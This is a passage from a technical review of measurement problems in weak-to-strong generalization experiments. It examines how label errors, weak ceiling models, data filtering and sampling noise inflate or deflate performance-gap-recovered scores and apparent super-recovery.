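The cancellation is exact only on average. Label errors shrink the measured differences between models by the factor 1 − 2e but don't shrink the sampling noise, so a PGR computed from a given number of items is less precise.

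### The low scores on preference data

Noisy labels might explain the poor results on ChatGPT preference data, where Burns and colleagues usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap. People disagree about preferences far more than about science questions, and a student is unlikely to match labels that are partly random.

Independent errors in the test labels also lower the ceiling model's measured accuracy, and the PGR stays the same. Take the earlier rough estimate that a single labeller picks the better reply 84% of the time, so that e = 0.16. If the true accuracies of the weak supervisor, the student and the ceiling model were 0.70, 0.76 and 0.80, the true PGR would be 0.60. The errors would reduce the measured accuracies to 0.636, 0.677 and 0.704, but the PGR would still be 0.60. Likewise, a measured PGR of 0.10 would mean a true PGR of 0.10, so independent noise in the test labels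 cannot by itself explain the low scores.

Burns and colleagues found one contributing cause in training. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the preference task often rose, then fell as it began to copy the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping training at peak accuracy, which could be identified only with the reference labels, typically added about 5 percentage points to the PGR. Most of the gap would still remain. The other possibilities are that students really generalize badly on this task, or that the labellers' errors are not independent of the models' errors.

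### More than two answer options

When a question has several options, a model and a key can both be wrong without agreeing. The items on which both are wrong then divide into those with the same wrong answer, which earn the model a point, and those with different wrong answers, which don't. If *v* is the share of items with the same wrong answer, the identity becomes

measured accuracy = a − e + u + v

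For two options, v equals u and the earlier formula returns. For k options, suppose that the errors are independent and that wrong answers are spread evenly over the k − 1 wrong options. A model that is wrong on a mislabelled item then picks the key's wrong answer with probability 1/(k − 1), and

measured accuracy = e/(k − 1) + a × (1 − ke/(k − 1))

Measured accuracy is again a linear function of true accuracy, so PGR is unchanged. With four options and e = 0.10, the measured accuracies in the first constructed case are 0.640, 0.744 and 0.813, and the PGR is still 0.60. As the number of options grows, measured accuracy approaches a(1 − e), because a model's wrong answer almost never matches a wrong label. A chess puzzle in which the model must produce a move is close to that limit, unless the position contains a tempting wrong move.

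Wrong answers are rarely spread evenly in practice. If the key contains the same wrong option that strong models often choose, those models get more undeserved points than the formula accounts for. This effect stays small as long as models are no more likely to be wrong on mislabelled items than on others. A model's undeserved points then cannot exceed e(1 − a), which is one percentage point for the ceiling in the first case.

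### Error rates that differ by class

Many answer keys make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Medical researchers treat this as normal and describe an imperfect reference test by its sensitivity and specificity instead of a single error rate. Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018), in *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, studied tests for infection with campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning. The traditional reference test is to grow the bacteria from a stool sample. It misses infections because the bacteria are fragile and often die before they can grow, but it rarely detects an infection that isn't there.

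Asselineau and colleagues analyzed five tests on 623 patients with a statistical model that treats the true infection status as unknown. They estimated the culture's sensitivity at 82.1%. Two of the newer tests had sensitivity and specificity above 97%. Scored against the culture, all the newer tests looked worse than that on both measures. Each infection that a new test detected but the culture had missed counted as a false alarm.

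Reference errors can severely distort a single measure. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) includes a simulation of a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90. The reference has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.70, and 30% of patients have the disease. These figures imply an apparent sensitivity of about 0.53 for the test, even when its errors are independent of the reference's within each class.

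To see what class differences do to PGR, let *p* be the share of truly positive items, and let e⁺ and e⁻ be the label error rates among truly positive and truly negative items. If the errors are independent within each class, a model's measured gain is

p(1 − 2e⁺) × (gain on positives) + (1 − p)(1 − 2e⁻) × (gain on negatives)

Label errors can now shrink gains in one class more than in the other. PGR is still unaffected if e⁺ and e⁻ are equal, or if the student recovers the same fraction of the ceiling's gain in both classes. Otherwise, PGR shifts towards the student's performance on the class with the cleaner labels.

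In a constructed example, half the items are truly positive, and the key wrongly marks 20% of those as negative but makes no errors on the rest, so e is 0.10 overall. The supervisor's accuracy is 0.70 in both classes, and the ceiling's is 0.90 in both. The student's accuracy is 0.90 on positives and 0.74 on negatives, which averages 0.82 and gives a true PGR of 0.60. Its measured PGR is only 0.50 because it is more accurate on the positives, where the key has errors. If its two accuracies were swapped, the measured PGR would be 0.70.

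Converting multiple-choice questions into two-way items creates this kind of imbalance, because a mistake in the original key always mislabels a negative item but only sometimes a positive one. In the earlier example of a four-option key that is wrong 3% of the time, about 2.9% of truly negative items and 1.0% of truly positive ones are mislabelled. Both rates are too low to move PGR much unless the student's gains are very lopsided.

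A score based on the area under the ROC curve, like EleutherAI's, avoids the problem. Let α be the share of items labelled positive that are truly negative, and β the share of items labelled negative that are truly positive. If the errors are independent within each class, comparing random pairs of items gives

measured area = (α + β)/2 + (1 − α − β) × true area

α and β depend only on the labels, so the line is the same for every model and PGR does not change, even when one kind of error is more common than the other.

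Label errors that vary with difficulty can distort PGR in the same way as errors that vary with class. The numbers in the constructed example stay the same if "positive" and "negative" are replaced with "hard" and "easy". Mislabelled items are probably more common among hard questions, where experts are unsure. If a student has caught up with the ceiling on the easy items but not on the hard ones, its measured PGR will be too high, because the label errors hide part of the ceiling's advantage on the hard items. Switching to the area under the curve does not fix this, since the errors are no longer independent within each class.

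### Errors that models repeat

The largest distortions occur when a model tends to give the same wrong answers as the reference labels. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which the reference test detects only half of all true cases and never gives a false alarm. The new test has a true sensitivity of 80%, and a study would measure 80% if the two tests' errors were independent. If the tests tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, the measured sensitivity is 96%, because the reference detects the easy cases and the new test detects them too.

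Dental X-rays provide a real example. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that detect inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the labels came from people who had read the same image as the system, or the source of the labels was unclear. When people label from the same image, a lesion that does not show up on it is missing from both the system's output and the labels. One commercial platform had a sensitivity of 92.3% when the reference was a consensus of such readers and 47.9% when it was a three-dimensional scan read separately. These figures come from different evaluations, so other differences may account for part of the gap.

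Alkhattab and Bokhary also cite a formal result by Walter and colleagues. If a test does better than chance and its errors are independent of the reference's, its apparent sensitivity is lower than its true sensitivity, unless the reference never gives a false alarm, as in the typhoid example. If the errors are related, apparent sensitivity can be too high or too low, depending on how common the disease is, how accurate the test and the reference are, and how strongly their errors are correlated. The data from such a comparison don't show which case applies.

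PGR is calculated from the scores of three models, and the key's errors may affect each score differently. In the second constructed case, e is again 0.10, and the ceiling has learned many of the key's errors.

| Model | True accuracy | u | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Strong student | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Strong ceiling | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.88 |

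The student is the better of the two large models, with a true PGR of 0.20/0.16 = 1.25. But the measured PGR is 0.16/0.22 = 0.73, so super-recovery looks like partial success.

The supervisor and the student repeat label errors exactly as often as expected by chance, but the ceiling repeats six in every ten, about four times the chance rate. This could happen if the key follows a consistent but mistaken rule, such as preferring the reply written for the question shown even when the other reply is more useful. The ceiling trains on thousands of examples of the rule and is large enough to learn it. The supervisor trained on labels from the same source but might be too small to learn the rule, in which case its labels would not pass the rule on to the student.

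The third case has the same error rate, but this time the student repeats the most errors.

| Model | True accuracy | u | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Strong student | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| Strong ceiling | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.81 |

The true PGR is 0.12/0.15 = 0.80, but the measured PGR is 0.16/0.11 = 1.45. The student appears to score five points above its ceiling when it is actually three points below it.

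This pattern is harder to explain, because the ceiling is normally trained on the reference labels and should share more of their errors than the student does. The ceiling's training labels may be better than the test labels, perhaps because someone cleaned only the training set. Alternatively, a small model may have produced the test labels, and the supervisor may make similar errors and pass them on to the student. A small supervisor might also learn mostly a simple bias from preference data, such as a preference for longer replies. The student would then learn mainly that bias from the supervisor's labels, while the ceiling would also learn the finer distinctions in the original labels.

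Burns and colleagues found that ordinary students often agreed with their supervisors noticeably more than the supervisors agreed with the reference labels, which means the students were copying some errors. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, which makes the third case less likely for the pairs of models that interest researchers most.

The student appears to beat the ceiling whenever it repeats label errors on more items than the ceiling does and twice that difference exceeds the ceiling's true lead. For example, a three-point lead is reversed if the student repeats label errors on just over 1.5% more of the items. A larger test set doesn't fix this. It reduces random variation around the wrong value, so the false super-recovery in the third case would only become more statistically significant.

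Shared errors could also explain part of the low recovery on preference data. In the earlier example, e is 0.16 and the true accuracies are 0.70, 0.76 and 0.80. If the ceiling has learned to repeat half of the labellers' errors, while the other two models' errors remain independent of the labellers', the ceiling's measured accuracy rises from 0.704 to 0.80. The measured PGR is then 0.25, although the true PGR is 0.60. Whether this happens depends on how much of the labellers' error is a consistent habit that a model can learn, rather than random disagreement.

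### Errors in the ceiling's training labels

So far the three models' true accuracies have been held fixed, and errors in the test set have only affected how well the experiment measures them. But the ceiling model also trains on reference labels, and errors in those labels can make it less accurate, which improving the test set won't fix. Cormack and Kołcz drew the same distinction for spam filters, where labels are used both to train the filters and to measure their mistakes.

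Random errors in training labels do less damage than one might expect. *Learning from Noisy Examples*, an early theoretical paper, showed that if a teacher's errors are independent and affect fewer than half of the examples, a learner can succeed by choosing the rule that agrees with the most labels. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) similarly showed that if every label has the same chance of being wrong, below one half, a method that becomes as good as possible at predicting the noisy labels also becomes as good as possible at predicting the true ones.

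These results assume plenty of data. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) illustrates why the amount matters with a toy problem that has eight possible inputs and labels that are wrong a quarter of the time. With one training example for each input, a classifier that fits every label also learns the wrong ones, so its true accuracy is 75%. With 32 examples, the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones for every input, and the classifier that fits the data best has a true accuracy of 100%.

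Chen and colleagues also proved that under random errors of this kind, no classifier has an expected score above 1 − e against the noisy labels, and only a perfect one reaches it. This gives a simple check on independence. Suppose an audit finds that 10% of test labels are wrong. If a model scores 95% against those labels, and chance can't explain the excess over 90%, the model must be reproducing some of the errors. A ceiling model that imitated the labelling process perfectly would score 100% with a true accuracy of only 90%, while a student that was always right would score 90%.

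Real labelling errors tend to be learnable. Cormack and Kołcz describe an earlier comparison in which mistakes made by email users harmed spam filters more than artificial random errors did. One technique for coping with noise worked well on the artificial errors but poorly on the users' errors. Consistent errors don't average out with more data, because each new example of the same kind repeats them.

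Label errors may do more harm when the model is larger. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, an audit of image datasets, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller compared 11-layer and 19-layer versions of the same network. They found that the smaller network would outperform the larger one on corrected labels if the prevalence of originally mislabelled images rose by just 5%. Larger networks may be better at learning both the task and the errors. This matters in a weak-to-strong experiment because the ceiling is by design the largest model trained on reference labels.

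Errors in the supervisor's training labels may make it less accurate, but the experiment needs an imperfect supervisor, and PGR measures the student's progress from whatever accuracy the supervisor has. If errors in the ceiling model's training labels reduce its accuracy, however, PGR compares the student with a ceiling that is too low.

The two effects on the ceiling work in opposite directions, so a partial correction can be misleading. In the first constructed case, the supervisor's true accuracy is 0.70 and the student's is 0.82, which gives a PGR of 0.60 against a ceiling of 0.90. If faulty training labels reduce the ceiling's true accuracy to 0.84 and teach it to repeat half of the errors in the test set, its measured accuracy is also 0.84, because the undeserved points equal the lost ones. With measured accuracies of 0.66 for the supervisor and 0.756 for the student, the measured PGR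 is 0.53.

If the researchers then correct every test label and score the same three models again, they get a PGR of 0.12/0.14 = 0.86. All three accuracies are now right, but the result is further from 0.60 than before, because the ceiling no longer gets points it didn't earn but is still less accurate from having been trained on wrong labels. To get back to 0.60, they would also have to correct the ceiling's training labels and retrain it. Correcting training labels usually costs much more than correcting test labels, because there are many more of them.

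## Students that outscore the ceiling

A strong student sometimes matches the reference labels more often than the ceiling, which is the same model trained on those labels. This is called *super-recovery*. In the strict sense, the student's lead must be statistically significant, meaning that a lead this large would rarely arise just from which test questions were drawn.

A PGR above 1 is weaker evidence, because a small gap between supervisor and ceiling inflates it. In a constructed example with 500 test questions, the supervisor scores 0.80, the ceiling 0.81 and the student 0.82. The PGR is 2, but the student answers only five more questions correctly than the ceiling. PGR can also exceed 1 when training fails. If the supervisor scores 0.70, the ceiling 0.68 and the student 0.66, the PGR is 2, although the student is the worst of the three. The difference between student and ceiling, with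 a test of its significance, is more informative.

### Choosing which weak labels to trust

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) introduced the term and reported students at or above the ceiling in several settings. They built a filter, called a trust function, that estimates which of the supervisor's labels are correct, and trained the student only on the labels it rated highest.

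The filter uses the supervisor's activations, the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. Uzunoğlu and colleagues took them from the last layer at the final token (word or part of a word) of the supervisor's answer. These activations can reflect both the question and the whole answer. A small neural network uses them to estimate the probability that the answer is correct.

To train this network, they ran the supervisor on a dataset with reference labels and marked each answer right or wrong. The network learned to predict the mark from the activations. They then used it to score answers to a different set of questions, without using the reference labels for those questions, and trained the student on the highest-scoring answers.

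In a chess experiment, the network's area under the ROC curve was 0.96 with activations from the end of the supervisor's answer, but only 0.74 with activations from the end of the question. The network was therefore using information from the answer, not just recognizing easy puzzles.

For the world-knowledge experiments, they trained the network on MMLU and applied it to five other multiple-choice datasets: OpenBookQA, SciQ, Social IQa, and the easy and challenge sections of ARC, a collection of science questions. The area under the curve was 0.996 to 1.000 on OpenBookQA and both parts of ARC, but 0.69 to 0.85 on SciQ and Social IQa.

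Near-perfect scores on three of the five datasets are suspicious. The network learned from about 100,000 MMLU examples, but MMLU itself has only about 16,000 exam questions, including the roughly 14,000 in its test set. The large training set distributed with MMLU is a collection of older datasets that includes ARC and OpenBookQA. If Uzunoğlu and colleagues used that collection, the network had probably trained on many of the same questions with their reference labels, and its scores would partly reflect memorized answers.

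### Two ways to measure recovery

Uzunoğlu and colleagues did not use the standard PGR. They calculated

recovery = (student − untrained student) / (ceiling − untrained student)

where "untrained student" means the strong model before any training on the task. Their formula measures how much of the benefit of training on reference labels the weak labels provide. PGR also gives the student credit for what the strong model could already do.

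The table compares the formulas for two students trained on randomly chosen weak labels, without the trust function. Accuracies are percentages averaged over the five world-knowledge datasets.

| | Qwen3-14B | OLMo2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 52.6 | 43.1 |
| Untrained student | 79.4 | 73.8 |
| Trained student | 86.0 | 74.7 |
| Ceiling | 87.0 | 81.2 |
| Recovery | 86.8% | 12.2% |
| PGR | 0.97 | 0.83 |

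For Qwen3-14B, the PGR is (86.0 − 52.6) / (87.0 − 52.6) = 0.97, but the untrained model would already have a PGR of 0.78. OLMo2-13B gained less than one point from training, so its PGR of 0.83 almost entirely reflects what it could do beforehand.

In chess, the untrained models scored zero because they could not produce a move in the required form. Recovery therefore equals the student's accuracy divided by the ceiling's, so learning the answer format counts as recovered ability. For OLMo2-13B trained on filtered chess labels, recovery is 76.1%, but the PGR is only 0.50.

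If the ceiling is higher than the scores of both the supervisor and the untrained student, both formulas give a value above 1 exactly when the student outscores the ceiling.

### How often the filtered students won

The next table gives the world-knowledge results with the trust function. The smallest model in each family supervised all the students in that family, including a copy of itself.

| Student | Student's accuracy | Ceiling's accuracy | Recovery | Significantly better |
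|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B (supervised by itself) | 50.5 | 49.6 | 113.9% | Student |
| OLMo2-7B | 73.7 | 73.8 | 98.9% | Neither |
| OLMo2-13B | 80.9 | 81.2 | 95.9% | Ceiling |
| Qwen3-0.6B (supervised by itself) | 61.6 | 61.9 | 96.8% | Neither |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.0 | 74.8 | 103.5% | Neither |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.0 | 80.6 | 93.0% | Ceiling |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9 | 85.2 | 96.2% | Neither |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.1 | 87.0 | 101.3% | Neither |

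Three of the eight recoveries exceed 100%, but only one student, OLMo2-1B, was significantly better than its ceiling. It learned from its own labels, so no stronger model was involved. Even this result is marginal, with a p-value of 0.025 in a one-sided test whose direction was chosen after the scores were known.

The filter still helped, raising OLMo2-13B from 74.7% to 80.9%, close to its ceiling. But in these results, students nearly matched models trained on the reference labels, with little sign that they surpassed them.

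The results were stronger on chess, where four of the eight students scored significantly above their ceilings. All four were Qwen3 models: the 0.6-billion-parameter model supervised by itself, and the 1.7-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. Qwen3-14B had the largest lead, at 4.2 points. The two larger OLMo2 students scored 12 and 13 points below their ceilings.

In mathematics, all five students scored below their ceilings, two of them significantly. Across all three domains, the student scored significantly higher than its ceiling in five of 21 comparisons and significantly lower in seven. Excluding the models that supervised themselves leaves three cases of super-recovery by a stronger student, all Qwen3 models playing chess.

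### Other students above the ceiling

Two more studies reported students that passed their ceilings. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), Shi, Cheng and colleagues trained large models on smaller models' solutions to mathematics problems. The small model answered each problem ten times, and they measured its confidence by how often it gave its most common answer. They trained the large model on the problems where the small model's confidence was high and discarded the rest. They then had the trained model answer the discarded problems and added its high-confidence answers to the training set. Finally, they trained a fresh copy of the large model on the combined set.

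The best students scored above the ceiling in three of four settings.

| Student and test | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 74.8 | 81.5 | 80.4 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 23.8 | 35.2 | 33.2 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek 67B, GSM8K | 48.4 | 72.9 | 75.7 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek 67B, MATH | 11.4 | 21.8 | 19.6 | 1.27 |

The two students led by only ten and eleven problems on the 500-problem MATH test. When Shi and colleagues tested the same DeepSeek student on 5,000 problems, its lead shrank from 2.2 points to 0.8 and its PGR from 1.27 to 1.07. They also tried many confidence thresholds and reported the one with the best test score, which favours the student.

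The same method did not produce super-recovery on SciQ, where a small Qwen model supervised two larger ones and the PGRs were 0.66 and 0.61. One possible reason is that a SciQ label contains only the answer, while the mathematics students learned from complete worked solutions.

The other study, by Le and colleagues, used human preference data. Their method, ANCHOR, penalizes the student during training if its internal activations move too far from those of the original pretrained model. When they trained and tested on the same dataset, ANCHOR's students beat their ceilings by an average of 0.11 points over 12 settings. Individual results ranged from 3.2 points below the ceiling to 2.5 above it, and the standard deviation between repeated training runs was as high as 0.77 points, so the average is best read as a tie.

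### What the ceiling measures

The student and the ceiling start as the same pretrained model, so the strong model can reach any accuracy the student reaches. Super-recovery means that the student beat the one training run that produced the ceiling, with its own examples, labels and settings. The simplest explanation is that the ceiling was poorly trained.

In the mathematics experiments, the ceiling depends heavily on which training run sets it. The strong model scored 80.4% on GSM8K when Shi and colleagues trained it on reference solutions with worked steps, but only 30.9% when they trained it on the final answers alone. Either score could serve as the ceiling, so a student that scored 60% could be well below the ceiling or well above it.

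Several results from the chess experiments suggest that the Qwen3 ceilings were too low. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained every ceiling on 50,000 puzzles, but they also tried smaller training sets with two of the models. Qwen3-4B scored 38.7% when trained on 25,000 puzzles and 36.3% when trained on 50,000. Its score with 25,000 puzzles was also higher than the 37.0% ceiling for Qwen3-8B, a model twice the size trained on twice as many puzzles. The Qwen3-8B student passed its ceiling with 38.0%, which is still lower than Qwen3-4B's 38.7%.

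The ceilings also differed greatly between the two model families. With the same number of puzzles and the same training settings, the ceiling was 54.5% for OLMo2-13B and 39.9% for Qwen3-14B. OLMo2 may have seen more chess during pretraining, or the settings may have suited it better. All the super-recoveries in chess occurred in the Qwen3 family, which had the lower ceilings.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues showed directly that Qwen3-14B could do better. They had the smallest Qwen3 model supervise a larger one, used that student to supervise the next, and continued up to the 14-billion-parameter model. The final student scored 48.2%, about eight points above its ceiling.

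Preference data provide an even clearer case. Le and colleagues tested four weak-to-strong methods on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that records which of two replies is safer, and all four beat the ceiling in both model families. The Llama ceiling, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the dataset's own labels, scored 89.3%. The same model scored 96.5% on this test when trained on RAIL, another safety dataset with less than a third as many examples. Even a 1-billion-parameter model trained on RAIL scored 93.6%. Beating 89.3% is therefore not evidence that weak labels drew out an exceptional ability.

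A ceiling may also be trained with less information than the student. In the world-knowledge experiments, the ceiling trained on at most 2,000 reference labels per dataset, as many as the student had weak labels. But the filter that chose the student's labels had been trained on about 100,000 reference labels. In chess, the researchers used 10,000 labelled puzzles to teach the supervisor to produce moves, and more to train the filter. Using training sets of equal size is sensible for comparing methods of selecting data, but it does not show how well a model could perform if trained on all the available reference labels.

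If the student leads because the ceiling model was trained poorly, the lead should shrink once researchers tune the ceiling model as carefully as the student. They would need to try different learning rates, amounts of data and stopping points, and choose among them without using the test set. If the lead remained, that would be strong evidence against this explanation.

### Wrong labels in the ceiling's training data

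The ceiling may also have learned from faulty reference labels, while the student learned from better ones. Uzunoğlu and colleagues argue that this happened in chess. About 95.3% of the moves selected by their filter matched the recorded solution. They checked the other 4.7%, roughly 2,400 of the 50,000 training puzzles, with the chess engine Stockfish, which rated many of the supervisor's moves above the recorded ones. They report that 66.1% of the selected moves led to a winning mate.

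Lichess takes care to ensure that each puzzle has a single clear solution, but it makes an exception for checkmate in one move. If several moves give mate, the puzzle records one of them and the site accepts any. A test that requires the recorded move marks the others wrong. Many of the disputed moves may therefore be equally good answers that the dataset does not list, in which case the recorded moves are not errors.

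To test whether these moves helped the student, Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the selected puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the recorded ones. The table shows accuracy after each kind of training. For the matched-difficulty row, they chose random puzzles with the same mix of difficulty ratings as the selected ones.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
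| Random puzzles, weak labels | 22.1 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Matched difficulty, weak labels | 24.8 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
| Selected puzzles, weak labels | 25.4 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Selected puzzles, reference labels | 24.8 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 43.6 |
| Ceiling | 23.0 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |

Replacing the moves with reference labels lowered accuracy for all four models, by 0.1 to 1.8 points. Qwen3-14B lost only 0.5 points of its 4.2-point lead over the ceiling, so the remaining 3.7 points must come from the choice of puzzles. For Qwen3-8B, the replacement turned a one-point lead into a 0.8-point deficit.

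These differences are small compared with other variation in the experiment. Qwen3-4B's ceiling, for example, fell 2.4 points when its training set doubled. The result is also harder to interpret because the test credits only the recorded move, so a student gets nothing for learning to prefer a different checkmate. The evidence supports the claim that some weak labels were as good as the reference labels, but not that this was the main cause of super-recovery. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also concluded that most of the gain came from selecting the data.

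The world-knowledge results support the same conclusion. On OpenBookQA, OLMo2-1B scored 1.6 points above its ceiling, a lead of eight questions out of 500. Every label the filter selected for this dataset agreed with the reference label, so better labels cannot explain the lead.

Replacing the moves tests only part of the explanation, though. The filter selects items on which the supervisor probably agrees with the reference label. A supervisor will rarely repeat an isolated slip in the reference labels, so the filter tends to leave out items with such slips unless the supervisor's answer is convincingly right. The ceiling trains on unfiltered items, including all the slips. Some of the benefit attributed to selection could therefore come from cleaner reference labels. This is unlikely to matter much in chess, where an engine checked the solutions, but it could matter in crowdsourced datasets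 such as SciQ.

A better test would be to correct the ceiling model's training labels and retrain it. If label errors held it back, it should catch up with the student and improve most on the datasets that had the most errors.

### Easier or cleaner examples

The choice of examples could give the student an advantage even if every reference label were correct. The filter favoured chess puzzles with lower difficulty ratings, and models may learn more from puzzles they can nearly solve.

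The table above shows that difficulty explains only part of the super-recovery. Training on random puzzles with the same mix of ratings improved the two smaller models by 2.7 points each. It slightly worsened the two larger models, which had the larger share of the super-recovery. But this comparison used the supervisor's unfiltered labels, many of which were wrong. Easy puzzles might still help large models when the labels are accurate. Training on random puzzles of matched difficulty with reference labels would separate the effect of difficulty from that of label errors.

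Shi and colleagues found that selecting only the easiest problems can hurt the student. On MATH, raising the required confidence reduced the average difficulty of the training problems from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale. It also changed the mix of topics, reducing the share of counting and probability problems from 10.8% to 4.3%. The Llama student's accuracy after the first stage was 27.2% at the lowest threshold and 34.4% at a threshold of 70%. It then fell to 22.6%, below the supervisor's 23.8%, when the researchers kept only problems on which all ten answers agreed.

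Uzunoğlu and colleagues also measured the gradients of different training examples, which are the directions in which the examples push the model. The selected chess puzzles pushed in more similar directions than the others. This similarity could make learning more efficient, but it does not identify the cause, because easier or less varied puzzles might produce the same pattern.

If selection explains super-recovery, a model trained on reference labels for the selected examples should do as well as the student. With Qwen3-14B, the largest student, it nearly did, scoring 43.6% against the student's 44.1%. With Qwen3-8B, the student still led by 1.8 points. A model trained this way is also a fairer ceiling for testing whether weak labels can replace reference labels, because it differs from the student only in its labels. Using this ceiling reduces the Qwen3-14B student's lead from 4.2 points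 to 0.5.

### Knowledge that only the supervisor has

A weak supervisor can know things that its stronger student does not. If the student learned them and kept its own abilities, it could outperform a model trained on the reference labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) studied whether this complementary knowledge contributes to weak-to-strong generalization.

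They first needed a measure of how similar two models are. Simple agreement is misleading, because two very accurate models agree on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. Their measure, called CAPA, compares observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own stated probabilities, averaged over all questions. To calculate the expected agreement, let p₁ and p₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. For questions with k options, unrelated models would agree with probability

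p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1)

The first term covers agreement on the correct option, and the second covers agreement on the same wrong one. In a constructed example with two options, the models are always fully confident and have accuracies of 0.70 and 0.80, so their expected agreement is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. If they actually agree on 81% of questions, κ is 0.19/0.38 = 0.50. As with Fleiss' kappa, 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

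Goel and colleagues paired four weak models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three strong ones of 7 to 9 billion, and trained every pair on 15 of the language tasks from the original weak-to-strong experiments. Students improved most on tasks where they differed most from their supervisors before training, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement.

Much of this correlation may arise simply because a strong model that does badly before training has little in common with a trained supervisor and plenty of room to improve. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student, the correlation weakened to −0.35. It was still statistically significant, but they acknowledge that it does not establish causation.

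Goel and colleagues then divided the test questions by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model had answered correctly. Students were right 71.9% of the time when only the ceiling model was right, which suggests that they were using their own abilities. They were right 42.2% of the time when only the supervisor was right, and Goel and colleagues attribute these successes to knowledge passed on by the supervisor.

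That attribution should be checked against a second ceiling, trained on the reference labels with a different random seed. Two training runs of the same model make different mistakes, so a student would correctly answer some of the questions the first ceiling got wrong even if it learned nothing from the supervisor. The second ceiling would show how often this happens. If it also answered about 42% of these questions correctly, there would be no need to assume that the supervisor had passed on any knowledge.

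Based on the same division of questions, Goel and colleagues proposed a higher ceiling, which counts a question as solvable if either the supervisor or the ordinary ceiling model answered it correctly. These are the averages over all 180 training runs:

| Model or ceiling | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong model before training | 75.1 |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2 |
| Strong student | 82.5 |
| Ordinary ceiling | 86.3 |
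| Revised ceiling | 89.2 |

These averages give a PGR of 0.46 with the ordinary ceiling and 0.33 with the revised one. A student might also exceed the revised ceiling, by correctly answering questions that both models got wrong. But even reaching it may be impossible in practice, because the student would have to choose correctly between the two models' answers on every question.

The two ceilings differ by 2.9 points, so the supervisor alone was right on 2.9% of the questions. Label errors can distort such a small group, because a question joins it whenever the supervisor's wrong answer matches a wrong label and the ceiling's answer is correct. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the labels are wrong at random. The ceiling alone is right on about 10% of questions, and one in twenty of those, or 0.5% of all questions, would move into the supervisor's group. The supervisor would then actually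 be wrong on about a sixth of the questions in its group.

On average, the students in this study finished 3.8 points below the ordinary ceiling. Whatever they learned from their supervisors did not make up for the questions they missed and the ceiling got right. Complementary knowledge could plausibly lead to super-recovery, but these experiments do not show that it is enough.

If a student outscores the ceiling because it learns from a supervisor with different knowledge, its extra correct answers should be concentrated on questions the supervisor also gets right. Leads should be larger when the supervisor's knowledge differs from the student's, and a model that supervises itself should gain no lead in this way. OLMo2-1B supervised itself and still produced the one significant lead in world knowledge, which counts against this explanation for that lead. The filter could have supplied useful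 information in that experiment, but that information would have come from the reference labels, not from a supervisor with different knowledge.

### Errors shared with the test labels

Under all of these explanations, the student could actually be more accurate than the ceiling run. It could also be no more accurate and score higher because it repeats more of the errors in the test labels.

The trust function could pass errors in the reference labels on to the student, because it learns to predict whether a weak label matches the reference label, which is not always the correct one. If the reference labels contain a consistent mistake, the trust function can learn to select weak labels with the same mistake. In chess, the supervisor, the trust function and the test all used labels from Lichess. However, the ceiling trains on the reference labels directly, so it would normally share more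 of their errors than the student does.

Label errors are a less plausible explanation for larger leads. By the arithmetic in the previous section, two equally accurate models can appear *L* points apart only if one repeats label errors on at least *L*/2 percent more of the items. OLMo2-1B's lead of 0.9 points in world knowledge would require a difference of only 0.45%, which is easy to imagine in crowdsourced data. Qwen3-14B's lead of 4.2 points in chess would require at least 2.1%, which seems unlikely for solutions checked by an engine.

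If shared errors caused the student's lead, the lead should come from mislabelled test items and disappear when someone relabels them without knowing which model gave which answer. A lead that remains on correct labels has another cause.

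## Chance and selection in recovery scores

A student can also exceed its ceiling by chance. PGR combines three accuracies, and each depends on which questions are in the test and how one training run turned out. Researchers can unintentionally make a lucky result more likely by trying many methods and reporting the one with the best score.

### Dividing by a small gap

In a constructed example with 1,000 test items, the weak supervisor scores 0.700, the ceiling 0.730 and the student 0.739. The PGR is 0.039/0.030 = 1.3, which looks like super-recovery.

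How much of this could be chance depends on how often the models differ. Let *q* be the share of items on which exactly one of two models is right, *d* the difference between their accuracies and *n* the number of items. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the error due to the draw of items, is

√((q − d²)/n)

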